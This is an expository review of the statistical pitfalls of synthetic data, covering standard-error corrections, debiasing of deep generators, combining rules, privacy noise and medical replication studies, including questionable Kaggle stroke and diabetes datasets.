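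Suppose a hospital measures a lab value with a standard deviation of 10 in 500 patients. Their average differs from the population average by chance, with a standard error of 10/√500 = 0.447. A generator fitted to these patients takes over their average, including the chance error. An analyst then draws s synthetic records, whose average varies around the generator's average with a standard error of 10/√s. The ordinary formula gives only this second error, but the true standard error includes both:

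√(10²/500 + 10²/s).

If the analyst tests a true hypothesis about the population average at the 5% level, the results are as follows:

| Synthetic records | Claimed standard error | True standard error | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.447 | 0.632 | 17% |
| 5,000 | 0.141 | 0.469 | 55% |
| 50,000 | 0.045 | 0.449 | 85% |

With 500 synthetic records, the analyst rejects the hypothesis if the synthetic average is more than 1.96 × 0.447 = 0.88 away from the hypothesised value. That distance is 1.39 true standard errors, so a larger gap occurs 17% of the time even when the hypothesis is true.

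This generator is unbiased, meaning that if the hospital repeated the whole process many times with new patients, the synthetic averages would centre on the population average. But the average of any one fitted generator differs slightly from the population average, and drawing more records doesn't reduce that error. It only gives the analyst a more precise estimate of the generator's average.

Decruyenaere and colleagues (2023), in *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal*, derive a correction that Raab and others had proposed earlier. With n real and s synthetic records, it is

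corrected standard error = ordinary standard error × √(1 + s/n).

For 50,000 synthetic records this gives 0.045 × √101 ≈ 0.449, and the false-positive rate returns to 5%, but the correction lowers power. A test on the 500 real patients would detect a true difference of 1.25 about 80% of the time. The corrected test would detect it 51% of the time with 500 synthetic records and 79% of the time with 50,000. Drawing more synthetic records raises power, but only up to the limit set by the real data. The correction also requires n, so a hospital that releases synthetic records should report how many real records the generator was trained on.

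### Why deep generators get worse as samples grow

The correction assumes that the generator's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as the error of an ordinary average does. Decruyenaere and colleagues checked this in a simulated population of patients with five variables: age, disease stage, a skewed biomarker, therapy and death. They drew samples of 50 to 5,000 patients, fitted several generators to each sample, and produced synthetic datasets of the same size. They repeated this 200 times for each sample size.

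Tests with ordinary standard errors rejected true hypotheses about the average age more than 5% of the time. Correcting the standard errors brought the rate down to about 5% for the statistical generators, such as a chain of regression models from the synthpop package, but not for a GAN (CTGAN) or a variational autoencoder (TVAE).

The GAN's results were worse with more data. The ordinary standard error for average age was 46% too small with 50 patients and 79% too small with 5,000. If the estimates were normally distributed around the true average, a nominal 5% test would give false positives about 29% of the time with 50 patients and 68% with 5,000. The correction would reduce the 68% only to about 56%.

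Suppose the true standard error is proportional to n⁻ᵃ, where n is the number of patients. If a = 0.5, a hundred times as many patients make the error ten times smaller. For the share of patients on therapy, the GAN's exponent was 0.19, so the same increase made the true error only about 2.4 times smaller. The formula's standard error still becomes ten times smaller, so it overstates the precision more and more as n grows.

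Decruyenaere and colleagues attribute the slow improvement to how deep generators are trained. Training balances bias against variance for a general criterion and smooths the data to avoid overfitting. That balance is not the best one for estimating a particular average or regression coefficient, so it leaves an error that shrinks slowly. The size of the error depends on the generator, the data and the quantity being estimated, so no simple factor like √(1 + s/n) can account for it.

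The GAN's data also showed almost no effect of age or therapy on death, even with 5,000 patients, so an analyst would probably have missed both real effects. Decruyenaere and colleagues had tuned the GAN with a similarity score averaged over individual columns, and they suspect this tuning contributed to the loss of these effects.

They then treated 45,222 records from a US census dataset as a population and drew samples of 5,000. This table shows how often nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true value:

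| Data and standard error | Average age | Effect of age on income |
|---|---|---|
| Real data | 95.5% | 98.0% |
| Synthpop, ordinary | 83.5% | 70.5% |
| Synthpop, corrected | 95.0% | 87.0% |
| CTGAN, ordinary | 12.2% | 59.4% |
| CTGAN, corrected | 13.2% | 77.2% |

The 83.5% for synthpop is almost exactly the figure expected from the hospital example for equal numbers of real and synthetic records. The correction was not enough for the effect of age on income, probably because synthpop generated income from other synthetic variables, some of which came from decision trees.

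Decruyenaere and colleagues advise using a parametric generator, meaning one with a statistical model of fixed form, if the goal is inference, but this depends on choosing a suitable model. In the simulation, synthpop was given the true pattern of dependence between the variables, whereas the neural generators had to learn it. Even so, synthpop overestimated the average of the skewed biomarker by 2% with 5,000 patients, because its default method didn't fit the skewed distribution. Decruyenaere and colleagues did not test diffusion models or language models, but expect them to have the same problem.

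### Correcting a generator for one analysis

A year later, much of the same group proposed a remedy for deep generators in *Debiasing Synthetic Data Generated by Deep Generative Models* (Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues, 2024). The method adjusts the trained generator's output for a chosen analysis without changing the generator.

For an average, the data holder draws a very large synthetic sample, perhaps a million records, to find the generator's average. If the generator's average age is 53.1 years and the real patients' is 52.0, the holder subtracts 1.1 years from every synthetic age. The generator's average then equals the real sample's, as in the hospital example, so the correction √(1 + s/n) works again.

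For a regression coefficient, such as the effect of a therapy on blood pressure, the holder calculates the generator's error b in that coefficient. The holder then adds

b × (Ã − E[A | X̃])

to each synthetic patient's blood pressure. Here Ã is 1 if the patient receives the therapy and 0 otherwise, and E[A | X̃] is the share of patients with the same characteristics who receive it in the generator's data. If half of them do and b is 2 mmHg, the adjustment adds 1 mmHg to treated patients and subtracts 1 mmHg from untreated ones. The difference between them grows by 2 mmHg.

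In simulations, this raised the GAN's exponent for average age from 0.01 to 0.50 and the autoencoder's from 0.21 to 0.47. Confidence intervals for the average then contained the true value about 95% of the time. Intervals for the therapy effect reached that level with the autoencoder but not with the GAN.

Decruyenaere and colleagues also treated 19,285 patients from a trial of aspirin for stroke as a full population, in which aspirin lowered the risk of death by 0.9 percentage points. They repeatedly drew 500 patients and generated 500 synthetic ones from each sample. Seven of the first 15 confidence intervals from unadjusted synthetic data missed the true difference, but none did after debiasing. The improvement is clear, but 15 intervals are too few to establish 95% coverage. If the true coverage were 90%, all 15 would still contain the true difference about a fifth of the time.

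The method has three main requirements:

- The generator must learn certain quantities fast enough, such as the average outcome for patients with given characteristics. Their errors generally have to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), and nobody knows whether deep generators achieve this.
- The data holder should train the generator on one part of the real data and calculate the adjustment on another. Decruyenaere and colleagues did not do this in their experiments, and they think it explains the GAN's remaining shortfall.
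- The data holder must know the analysis in advance. Adjusting one table for several analyses at once remains future work.

The adjusted table may be of little use for anything else. Shifting every age corrects the average but does not restore a missing tail. If the holder adds 0.02 to a column that records death as 0 or 1, the values become 0.02 and 1.02, which give the right average but make no sense for individual patients.

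### Combining several synthetic datasets

An older approach is to release several synthetic datasets and use the differences between them to measure uncertainty. Raghunathan, Reiter and Rubin (2003), in *Multiple imputation for statistical disclosure limitation*, developed the rules for fully synthetic data. The analyst calculates the same estimate in each of m datasets and averages the results. The variance of this average is approximately

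T = (1 + 1/m)b − ū,

where b is the variance of the m estimates around their average, and ū is the average of the squared standard errors that the ordinary formula gives within each dataset.

*G-formula for causal inference via multiple imputation* (2023) explains that b contains two kinds of variation. The estimates differ because the real data leave the population value uncertain, and because each dataset is a new random sample. Subtracting ū makes the uncertainty smaller by removing the second kind, which the analyst would otherwise count too heavily.

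In the hospital example, suppose the generator produces ten datasets of 500 records each, and before each one it draws a new population average from the range that the real data make plausible. Then b is about 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 and ū is about 0.2, so T = 1.1 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.24. This is the correct variance, and its square root gives a standard error of 0.49. With many more datasets, the standard error approaches 0.447, the value from the real patients.

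The formula fails if the generator keeps the same average for all ten datasets. In that case b is only about 0.2, and T averages 0.02 when the true variance is 0.22. Nearly half the time, T would even be negative. (With ten datasets, it is negative about one time in ten even if the hospital follows the right procedure.)

Reiter (2004), in *Significance tests for multi-component estimands from multiply imputed, synthetic microdata*, gives the conditions for the rule. The program must draw each dataset from the posterior predictive distribution, redrawing the model's parameters each time to reflect the uncertainty that remains after fitting the real data. The model must be appropriate, and the uncertainty about the estimate must be roughly normal. When the model was correct, Reiter's nominal 5% tests of several coefficients at once rejected true hypotheses in 4.4% to 7.2% of simulations. Reiter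 points out that the correct model is usually unknown in practice.

A different rule, b/m + ū, applies to partially synthetic data, which keeps the original people but replaces some of their values with artificial ones. This rule also gives the correct 0.22 for the ten datasets from one fixed generator, because each has as many records as the real data. Analysts therefore need to know how the holder produced the datasets before choosing a formula. Neither rule solves the problem of deep generators, because comparing the datasets can't reveal an error they all share.

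### Noise added for privacy

Differential privacy adds another source of error because the generator is trained on statistics that contain deliberate noise. If 20% of 500 patients have a complication, that share has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points from sampling alone. A standard method adds random noise to the count, and a smaller privacy setting ε means more noise and stronger protection. If ten counts share a total ε of 1, each gets 0.1, and the noise in each has a standard deviation of about 14 patients, or 2.8 percentage points. The share in 500 synthetic records then has a true standard error of about 3.8 points, more than twice the 1.8 that the ordinary formula gives.

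*Does Differentially Private Synthetic Data Lead to Synthetic Discoveries?* (2024) measures how such data affects the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than in another. In experiments with 1,000 repetitions and no real difference between the groups, three methods of generating private data led to a high rate of false positives when the privacy parameter ε was below 5. Only one method in the study, a smoothed histogram, avoided highly inflated false-positive rates. But in most settings the test had low power on data from that method, so it often missed real differences.

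Combining rules can help with some private generators. In *Inference With Combining Rules From Multiple Differentially Private Synthetic Datasets*, Nombo and Charest (2024) tested the rule b/m + ū on five datasets from each of six generators. The rule gave accurate results for one GAN and one copula model, and sometimes for another GAN. It worked when the estimates had little bias and the differences between datasets captured the effect of the privacy noise. To capture that effect, the data holder has to repeat the private fitting for every dataset, so five datasets at a given ε use five times as much of the privacy budget as one. The copula result is weaker evidence than it seems, because Nombo and Charest later found a mistake in the proof that this model protects privacy.

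Data holders can also publish a few noisy summary statistics instead of synthetic records. The distribution of the noise is public, so analysts can account for the noise in their standard errors. *Noise-Calibrated Inference from Differentially Private Sufficient Statistics in Exponential Families* (2026) studies this approach for a family of models that includes the normal and binomial distributions.

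### Adding synthetic records to real ones

Researchers who still have the real data sometimes add synthetic records to make an estimate more precise. In the hospital example, pooling the 500 real patients with 500 synthetic ones makes the estimate less precise. The ordinary formula gives a standard error of 10/√1,000 = 0.316, but the true standard error is 0.5, compared with 0.447 for the real patients alone. The false-positive rate is about 22%, higher than with the synthetic patients alone.

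Abdel-Azim and colleagues distinguish this kind of pooling from what they call synthetic data-assisted methods. Pooling can improve an estimate if the generative model is correct and accurately estimated, for instance using outside data, and if the analyst accounts for the uncertainty that the generator adds. Assisted methods still base the estimate on the real data, so it can be valid even if the generative model is wrong. These methods apply when the real data come from the population of interest. It is still largely an open question how to obtain valid confidence intervals when researchers use synthetic data to represent a different population.

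The simplest assisted method uses synthetic data only to choose a setting, such as the kernel for a two-sample test, and then runs the test on real data. If the test is valid for every kernel, a poor generator can reduce its power but can't increase its false-positive rate.

Prediction-powered inference uses a model to fill in missing outcomes. Suppose the hospital knows the outcome for 500 patients and has the other variables for 50,000 more. A model trained on separate data predicts the outcome for everyone, and the hospital calculates

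average prediction for the 50,000 + average of (actual − predicted) for the 500.

If the model's predictions are 3 points too high on average, the second term subtracts those 3 points. The standard error depends mainly on how much the prediction errors vary. If the standard deviation is 10 for the outcome and 6 for the errors, the standard error is 0.27, as precise as an estimate from about 1,360 patients with known outcomes. If the errors instead have a standard deviation of 12, the standard error is 0.54, and the hospital would have gotten a more precise estimate from the 500 patients alone.

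The gain comes from real information about another 50,000 people. It also depends on the strong assumption that the 500 patients with known outcomes are a random subset. If doctors recorded outcomes mainly for sicker patients, the model's average error among those patients might not apply to the rest.

SynSurr, which Abdel-Azim and colleagues consider more robust, needs a weaker assumption. The chance that an outcome is missing may depend on what the hospital has recorded about the patient. The analyst first uses the recorded characteristics X to explain the predicted outcomes of all patients, and keeps the residual ê, the part that X does not explain. The analyst then fits

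Y = Xβ + êα + error

to the patients with known outcomes. Since ê is almost uncorrelated with X, including it barely changes β, but it explains some of the variation in Y and so makes the estimate of β more precise. The gain is largest when the predictions are good and only a small share of patients have known outcomes.

These methods can be useful in clinical trials. Kulynych and colleagues report that Poulet and others found that prediction-powered inference with predicted trial outcomes increased statistical power. Adding entirely synthetic patients and analysing them with the usual formulas has no such justification. Kulynych and colleagues also warn that the available methods cover only certain analyses, such as means, quantiles and some regressions, and that a valid method may not make an estimate more precise.

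Methods for fully synthetic records are newer. In *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data*, Byun, Gupta and colleagues (2025) study collections of text in which people have labelled only a small part, for example by rating how polite online requests are. A language model writes one synthetic text for each real one, labelled or not, and then labels the synthetic texts. Because each synthetic text has a real counterpart, the two can be correlated.

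The analyst compares the synthetic counterparts of the labelled texts with those of the whole collection. If the first group is more polite, the labelled real texts are probably more polite than the collection too, so the method lowers its estimate. The size of this adjustment depends on how well the synthetic results predict the real ones. If they predict nothing, the estimate is no worse than one from the labelled texts alone, at least in large samples. Synthetic patients drawn independently from a generator don't correspond to particular real patients, so the method can't use them to make this adjustment.

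## Consequences in medicine

A fault in synthetic records affects patients only if it changes a conclusion and somebody acts on that conclusion. Several research groups have run the same medical analyses on real and synthetic records to find out which conclusions change. The main result of a large study is usually the same in both. Results about small subgroups, rare conditions, side effects and the size of a treatment's benefit are less reliable. None of these comparisons reports an injured patient, so the harms described for them below are hypothetical.

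### The main findings of ordinary studies

The early evidence was encouraging. In *Analyzing Medical Research Results Based on Synthetic Data*, Reiner Benaim, Almog and colleagues (2020) repeated five studies at Rambam, a 1,000-bed hospital in Haifa. The hospital uses MDClone, a commercial system that lets researchers analyse synthetic patient records before an ethics board gives them access to the real ones. For each study, the team generated five synthetic datasets and compared the results with those from the real records. For three studies, they also generated 1,000 datasets to see how much the results varied.

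One study compared two insulins, detemir and glargine, in 4,677 inpatients. Detemir binds to albumin, a protein in the blood, so doctors worried that it might cause low blood sugar in patients who have little albumin. In these patients, low blood sugar was more common with detemir than with glargine, both in the real records and in all 1,000 synthetic datasets. On average, the risk in the synthetic data was 0.3 percentage points too low for detemir and 0.6 too high for glargine. Another study followed 4,590 patients with heart failure. Those with the most urea in their blood at admission died at 1.67 times the rate of those with the least, and the synthetic ratios were only slightly lower, so a doctor would have drawn the same conclusion from either source.

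Synthetic data was less accurate for small groups in a third study, which compared kidney injury after contrast-enhanced MRI in 718 patients and contrast-enhanced CT in 12,592. Among patients with diabetes, all five synthetic datasets showed less kidney injury after MRI than the real data did, which made MRI look safer relative to CT. Each MRI subgroup had only 18 to 21 cases of kidney injury, and the system also removes values that could identify someone in a small group. A radiologist who trusted the synthetic result might choose MRI for a diabetic patient because of an exaggerated safety advantage.

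Reiner Benaim and colleagues note that even these odds ratios fell within the 95% confidence intervals from the real data. But that test is easy to pass when the group is small. With about 20 cases, a synthetic odds ratio could be roughly a third too low and still fall within the interval. The usual procedure at Rambam gives some protection, because researchers can repeat the analysis on real records once they have approval. However, hospital policy also allows them to publish findings from the synthetic data.

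El Emam, Mosquera and colleagues (2024), in *An evaluation of the replicability of analyses using synthetic health data*, also tested whether the synthetic results were valid for the population. They treated three real datasets as populations and drew 1,000 samples from each. They then fitted a chain of decision trees and a GAN (CTGAN) to every sample and estimated one effect by logistic regression:

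| Source | Patients per sample | Effect of interest | True odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon cancer trial | 1,420 | Bowel obstruction on five-year survival | 1.8 |
| Canadian health survey | 903 | Sex on cardiovascular health | 1.47 |
| Danish colon cancer register | 2,625 | Sex on complications after surgery | 1.58 |

The samples were just large enough for a study of real patients to detect the effect 80% of the time. With m synthetic datasets of k records each, generated from n real ones, the team calculated the variance of the combined estimate as

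T = v̄ (k/n + 1/m),

where v̄ is the average variance that the ordinary formula gives within each dataset. One dataset of the original size doubles the variance, as in the correction described earlier, but ten datasets add only 10%. Making each of the ten datasets ten times larger would reduce that 10% to 1%, so there is little to gain from it.

Combining ten datasets from the decision trees gave estimates with almost no bias, confidence intervals with about the right coverage, and power close to 80%. In the colon cancer data, the synthetic and real analyses agreed on the direction and statistical significance of the effect in more than 80% of samples. A single dataset without the correction gave confidence intervals with the wrong coverage. The GAN did well on the Danish register, but on the other two sources its estimates were biased and its power was poor. El Emam and colleagues had worked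 more with decision trees than with GANs, and they used a version of CTGAN with limited tuning, so a better GAN might have come closer to the decision trees' results.

These results support using synthetic data to study one main effect in a sample large enough to show it. For example, a surgeon could learn from such data that bowel obstruction worsens survival. The study did not test interactions, such as whether obstruction reduces survival more in older patients.

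### Predicting a patient's risk

Synthetic data also preserved predictive performance in a much larger population. *High‐Fidelity Synthetic Data Replicates Clinical Prediction Performance in a Million‐Patient Diabetes Cohort* uses the records of 908,673 adults in Andalusia who were diagnosed with diabetes between 2003 and 2022. Each record lists the patient's visits in order, with age and diagnoses. The researchers trained an autoencoder on 80% of the patients and generated cohorts of 800,000 synthetic patients. They discarded about 12% of the synthetic patients, mostly for lacking a diabetes diagnosis or a recorded sex.

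The task was to predict chronic kidney disease from a patient's history up to the diabetes diagnosis. On held-out real patients, a model trained on real records reached an area under the curve of 0.73, and one trained on synthetic records reached 0.70. The two models relied on much the same predictors. The researchers consider the synthetic data good enough because the 4.1% loss is below a 5% limit suggested elsewhere. But random guessing scores 0.5, so training on synthetic data removed about 13% of the model's advantage over guessing.

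How much this matters depends on how a hospital uses the predictions. If it offers kidney tests to the 10% of patients with the highest predicted risk, slightly worse ranking means a few more patients who later develop kidney disease miss an early test. If it uses the predicted risks themselves, for example to plan how many kidney specialists to employ, the errors could be larger. Chronic kidney disease differed more between the real and synthetic cohorts than any other condition, probably because the patients' histories stop when it appears. The area under the curve measures only ranking, so it would not reveal a wrong overall rate.

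A generator can also score well on fidelity and still make predictions worse. Faul and colleagues studied SCORE2, a European calculator that estimates a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. It requires the patient's blood pressure and two cholesterol values, which a doctor may not have at a first consultation. A statistical model can estimate the missing values from age and body mass index if it has learned how these vary together.

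Faul and colleagues trained such a model on data from several generators, each fitted to the records of the 359 women in Bern. They then tested it on real women whose three values they had hidden. The table compares a common fidelity measure with the error of the risk predictions, and lower is better for both:

| Training data | Jensen–Shannon divergence (thousandths) | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
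| Real records | – | 0.340 |
| Vine copula | 3.34 | 0.343 |
| Gaussian mixture copula | 3.38 | 0.346 |
| Each column generated separately | 3.35 | 0.395 |
| Gaussian copula | 13.94 | 0.358 |
| CTGAN | 31.60 | 0.550 |

A vine copula builds the joint distribution from a series of two-variable copulas. The generator that treats each column separately preserves no relations between variables, yet its fidelity score is as good as that of the best copulas. Predictions based on its data have a 16% higher error than those based on real records. The ordinary Gaussian copula has a much worse fidelity score but leads to better predictions. Among the study's other fidelity measures, a version of maximum mean discrepancy that scales each variable separately showed the fault, while the standard version barely distinguished this generator from the best ones.

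Blood pressure tends to rise with age, but a model that hasn't learned this fills in the same range of values for a woman of 45 and a woman of 65. The calculator would then tend to overstate the younger woman's risk and understate the older woman's, so the older woman's doctor might not offer her treatment. Faul and colleagues measured the prediction errors but not their effect on treatment. They also compared the predictions with the SCORE2 result from complete data, so the study doesn't show how well any of the models would predict actual heart attacks.

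### Disease histories and rare conditions

The Andalusian researchers also checked whether their synthetic patients fell ill at the right ages. In the real cohort, women received slightly more diagnoses than men in early adulthood, men received more between about 45 and 65, and women received clearly more in later life. Some synthetic cohorts followed this pattern, but in others it appeared too late or fluctuated in ways that made no clinical sense.

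The researchers measured the mismatch with dynamic time warping, a measure of the distance between two curves that allows for delays. Curves from different random parts of the real data were about 0.01 apart. The curves of five synthetic cohorts, generated from the same training data and differing only in random seed, were between 0.25 and 0.64 from the real curve.

The usual scores did not show which cohort to choose. The cohort with the worst curve had the best score for pairs of variables, 0.971, while the cohort with the best curve scored 0.970. This difference is too small to be meaningful, so the score did not help detect this fault. A health service that used the cohort with the worst curve to decide at what age to invite women and men for heart checks could choose the wrong ages. The team has released synthetic cohorts to other researchers through a scientific conference, so the people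 who analyse them may have no real records to compare them with.

The relative error in prevalence also rose sharply for conditions that affect fewer than 5% of patients. The root mean square of this error was 65% across all conditions and still 46% without the rare ones. Yet the correlation between real and synthetic prevalence was 0.989, because a few very common conditions largely determine it. If a disease affects 1% of real patients and 1.65% of synthetic ones, the correlation hardly changes, but a hospital that planned its clinics from the synthetic figure would expect 65% too many patients with the disease.

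Some pairs of rare conditions that tend to occur together in real patients even tended to exclude each other in the synthetic ones. A doctor who had learned from the synthetic data might not look for the second condition after finding the first. As with the synthetic complications discussed earlier, generating more patients would not correct this.

### Treatment effects

To estimate a treatment's effect from ordinary patient records, an analyst has to account for how doctors chose who received it. *OncoSynth* tests whether synthetic records of cancer patients preserve both the pattern of these choices and the effect of treatment on survival. The real records come from a US cancer registry. In the lung cancer data, 20,528 patients received radiotherapy and 16,600 have no record of it. In the breast cancer data, 13,305 women had chemotherapy after surgery and 3,741 had it before.

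The proposed generator works in three steps that follow the order of events in a clinic:

1. A diffusion model generates the patient's characteristics, such as age and tumour size.
2. A classifier estimates the probability that such a patient receives the treatment, and the program assigns treatment accordingly.
3. A survival forest, which is a collection of decision trees for follow-up data, generates the survival time and whether the record is censored.

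The researchers compared this sequential generator with CTGAN and with TabDiff, a diffusion model that generates all the columns together. They estimated treatment effects from the real and the synthetic patients with the same method, then compared the estimates on held-out real patients. These are the average errors over five runs:

| Measure | CTGAN | TabDiff | Sequential generator |
|---|---|---|---|
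| Lung: distance between single columns | 0.084 | 0.046 | 0.031 |
| Lung: error in each patient's probability of treatment | 0.131 | 0.104 | 0.030 |
| Lung: error in the average treatment effect (months) | 0.73 | 1.88 | 0.25 |
| Breast: error in the average treatment effect (months) | 1.70 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

On the lung cancer data, TabDiff was better than CTGAN on every fidelity measure except the distribution of survival times, but its error in the treatment effect was more than twice as large. Median survival among the lung patients was 12 months with radiotherapy and 7 months without, so an error of almost two months could change how worthwhile the treatment seems. On the breast cancer data, TabDiff had the smaller error. A user could not have relied on the fidelity scores or the result for one cancer to choose between the generators for the other.

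Both ordinary generators also reproduced doctors' treatment choices inaccurately. In the lung cancer data, the estimated probability that a patient would receive radiotherapy was wrong by 10 to 13 percentage points on average, compared with 3 for the sequential generator. An analyst who uses these probabilities to make the treated and untreated groups comparable would weight patients incorrectly, which could make radiotherapy look better or worse than it is.

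*OncoSynth* attributes the improvement to the order of the generation steps. When a generator produces all the columns at once, information about survival can influence the choice of treatment, although no doctor knows in advance how long a patient will live. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of order, because the sequential generator also uses different models for treatment and survival, and those models may suit the task better. A generator that learned the joint distribution perfectly would give the right treatment effect whatever order it used.

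Even the best generator can only reproduce the effect found in the registry. Women who had chemotherapy before surgery had larger tumours than the others, with a median of 55 mm against 35 mm, and more of them died. The analysis adjusts for tumour size, but doctors may also have considered things the registry does not record. Any resulting bias would carry over to the synthetic patients.

Baschet and colleagues argue that using synthetic data to copy a registry requires different evidence from using it to estimate what would have happened under another treatment. For example, a researcher could assign radiotherapy to every synthetic lung patient and see how long they live. Close agreement with the registry would not validate the resulting survival times for the kinds of patients who almost never received radiotherapy.

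### Subgroups and side effects

In a clinical trial, chance decides who receives the treatment, so the generator doesn't have to learn doctors' choices. But regulators look at many results besides the main one. Demuth, Rousseau and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-by-Design Approach to Generate Two Virtual Clinical Trials for Multiple Sclerosis*, tried to reproduce all the published results of two large trials. CLARITY compared the drug cladribine with a placebo, and ADVANCE compared two dosing schedules of peginterferon with a placebo. (The research team included employees of both manufacturers and of the company that sells the generator.)

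The generator creates one synthetic patient, or "avatar", for each real one. It finds the k real patients most similar to that patient and draws the avatar at random from the area around them. A larger k gives more privacy but makes the avatars of unusual patients more typical. Demuth and colleagues tried many settings and generated 1,080 versions of each trial. A synthetic result counted as a match if it lay within the published 95% confidence interval, had the same direction as the published result, and led to the same conclusion about statistical significance.

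The main result, the effect on relapses, matched in 72.5% of the CLARITY versions and 80.8% of the ADVANCE versions. But only four of the 1,080 CLARITY versions matched all the main and secondary results on efficacy. No ADVANCE version matched them all for both dosing schedules, though 14 did for the schedule the manufacturer sells.

The first application for approval of cladribine covered everyone with relapsing-remitting multiple sclerosis, but it was withdrawn over concerns about tumours, which six patients on cladribine developed and none on the placebo. Later analyses of patients who had at least two relapses in the year before the CLARITY trial were critical for approval in that group. The synthetic version of the trial data that Demuth and colleagues selected reproduced the results of the tests of whether the drug worked differently in these patients. It also had five patients with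 tumours on cladribine and none on the placebo.

This is better evidence than the match on the main results, because the researchers had selected the version for its match on efficacy in the whole trial. But it is one version out of 1,080, and they could find it only because they knew the real results. A company that generated a single synthetic trial with the default settings would have got a version in which the share of patients with serious adverse events was far lower than in the real trial. A regulator who saw only those data might have underestimated the drug's risks and approved it for too many people. No regulator did so, and health authorities have not agreed on criteria for accepting such data as evidence.

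The default settings also distorted the size of the benefit. Most patients had no new brain lesions and a few had many, so making unusual patients more like the rest lowered the averages. In ADVANCE, the average number of active lesions at two years was 0.47 in the real data and 0.14 in the synthetic data. The synthetic data mostly preserved ratios between drug and placebo, but often not absolute rates.

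Doctors need absolute rates to weigh a drug's benefit against its side effects. Suppose patients have 0.30 relapses a year on a placebo and 0.15 on a drug. Treating about seven patients for a year prevents one relapse. If a generator divides both rates by three, the drug still halves relapses in the synthetic data, but a doctor would have to treat 20 patients for a year to prevent one. A doctor relying on those data might reasonably decide that the drug isn't worth its side effects.

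Demuth and colleagues published the placebo groups of the two selected versions as open data. They say the synthetic data have lost too much detail to serve as the control group for a new drug, a use that would spare real patients from taking a placebo. If the synthetic placebo patients had too few lesions, a drug that works would look less effective, and its developer might abandon it.

In CLARITY, a model trained on real patients to predict relapses had an area under the curve of only 0.57 on other real patients, while a model trained on the selected synthetic version reached 0.70 on real patients. This result looks better than it is, because the generator had learned from all the patients in the trial, including those in the real test set. That overlap may be the simplest explanation for the gain. Demuth and colleagues suggest that the synthetic data smooth out noise, or that the gain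 comes from exaggerated differences in how common the outcomes are.

### Medical images

Many hospitals have too few labelled scans to train a model, and synthetic images could supplement or replace them. Folguera-Profitós (2026) reviewed 160 studies of synthetic medical images from January 2020 to September 2025, about three quarters of which used GANs.

When researchers trained models only on synthetic images, the models usually did worse than those trained on real ones. For segmentation, which means outlining an organ or tumour, the median change in the Dice coefficient was −10.2%. The coefficient measures the overlap between the model's outline A and the correct outline B:

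Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|).

The overlap score is 1 if the outlines match exactly and 0 if they don't overlap. A relative fall of 10.2% would lower a score of 0.80 to about 0.72.

The Dice coefficient doesn't show what kind of error the model makes. A coefficient of 0.72 can mean that the model's outline lies inside the tumour and misses 44% of it. It can also mean that the outline contains the whole tumour plus healthy tissue equal to 78% of the tumour's size. If a doctor planned radiotherapy from the first outline without correcting it, part of the tumour would go untreated. With the second, the radiation would damage healthy tissue. The review shows that overlap falls, but not that any patient received the wrong dose.

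Adding synthetic images to real ones gave better results. The median study reported these improvements over real images alone:

| Measure | Median improvement |
|---|---|
| Precision (share of positive results that are correct) | 7.8% |
| Recall (share of real cases that the model finds) | 5.3% |
| Accuracy | 4.3% |
| Area under the curve | 4.0% |
| Dice coefficient | 1.2% |

Higher recall means a model misses fewer cases of disease, and higher precision means fewer healthy people need further tests. The gain in outlining is so small that a hospital might do as well by labelling a few more real scans.

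These medians come from studies of different diseases, scanners and models, and many of the studies reported incomplete statistics. Folguera-Profitós therefore described the results without pooling them. Only 60 of the 160 studies had a low overall risk of bias. Researchers may also be more likely to publish a method that improved their model than one that didn't. The evidence supports trying synthetic images in addition to real ones, but a hospital still has to measure the gain on its own patients.

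### Two datasets of unknown origin

In all the cases so far, researchers knew which records were real. Gibson, White and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, investigated two tables of patient data, one about stroke and the other about diabetes. Nobody seems to know which records in them are real. Both tables are on Kaggle, a Google-owned website where users share datasets and compete to build models.

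Gibson and colleagues checked the stroke and diabetes datasets against nine items on the origin of data from TRIPOD+AI, a reporting checklist for medical prediction models. The datasets met none of the nine, according to QUT (2026), the Australian university where the researchers work. Neither dataset comes with information about when, where, why or how the data were collected. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* reports that they also contain thousands of duplicated patients and very few missing values. Real hospital records usually have many gaps.

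It is unknown whether the records are synthetic. They could be generator output, invented numbers, or altered real records. When Gibson complained, a Kaggle representative replied that the company was working on ways to highlight synthetic data better. That suggests Kaggle suspected the data was synthetic, but it doesn't establish where these two tables came from.

If a table's origin is unknown, nobody can carry out the checks described so far, because there are no real data to compare it with. A researcher can still split the table into training and test sets, but high accuracy then shows only that the model has learned the patterns in the table. Duplicates can raise that accuracy further. Suppose a model predicts the outcome correctly for 70% of new patients, but 30% of the test patients also appear in the training set and the model reproduces their recorded outcomes. Its measured accuracy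 would be 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 70% = 79%.

Gibson and colleagues found 125 published studies that used the two tables to build prediction models, and 86 review articles that cite those models. A doctor who reads one of the reviews may not notice that part of the evidence comes from data nobody can verify. Some of the studies named different sources for the stroke data, including clinics in Bangladesh and the World Health Organization.

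Some of the models probably reached patients. Gibson and colleagues found evidence that three were used clinically, and a medical device patent cites another. Retraction Watch describes one article stating that a hospital in Indonesia would use its model, another reporting a successful stroke diagnosis, and a third whose researchers said they were deploying their model in a local heart clinic. At least two models are publicly available online.

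The records have no known connection to real patients. If the table gives the wrong relation between blood sugar and stroke, for example, a calculator trained on it could underestimate the risk for a person at high risk, who might then not get a drug to lower blood pressure. A calculator that overstates the risk could lead to unnecessary tests and treatment. Researchers published the models, and some clinicians probably used them. Gibson warns that such models could harm patients, but nobody has traced an injury to either dataset.

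A Kaggle spokesperson told Retraction Watch that synthetic datasets on the site are for benchmarking and development, not for medical decisions. Kaggle relies on users to describe the origin of what they upload, so researchers who download the data have to check its origin themselves. Many of them seem to have relied on each other instead. When Gibson and his colleague Adrian Barnett questioned one paper, its corresponding author cited 25 other articles that had used the same dataset. The journal later retracted the paper because the researchers could not show where the data came from.

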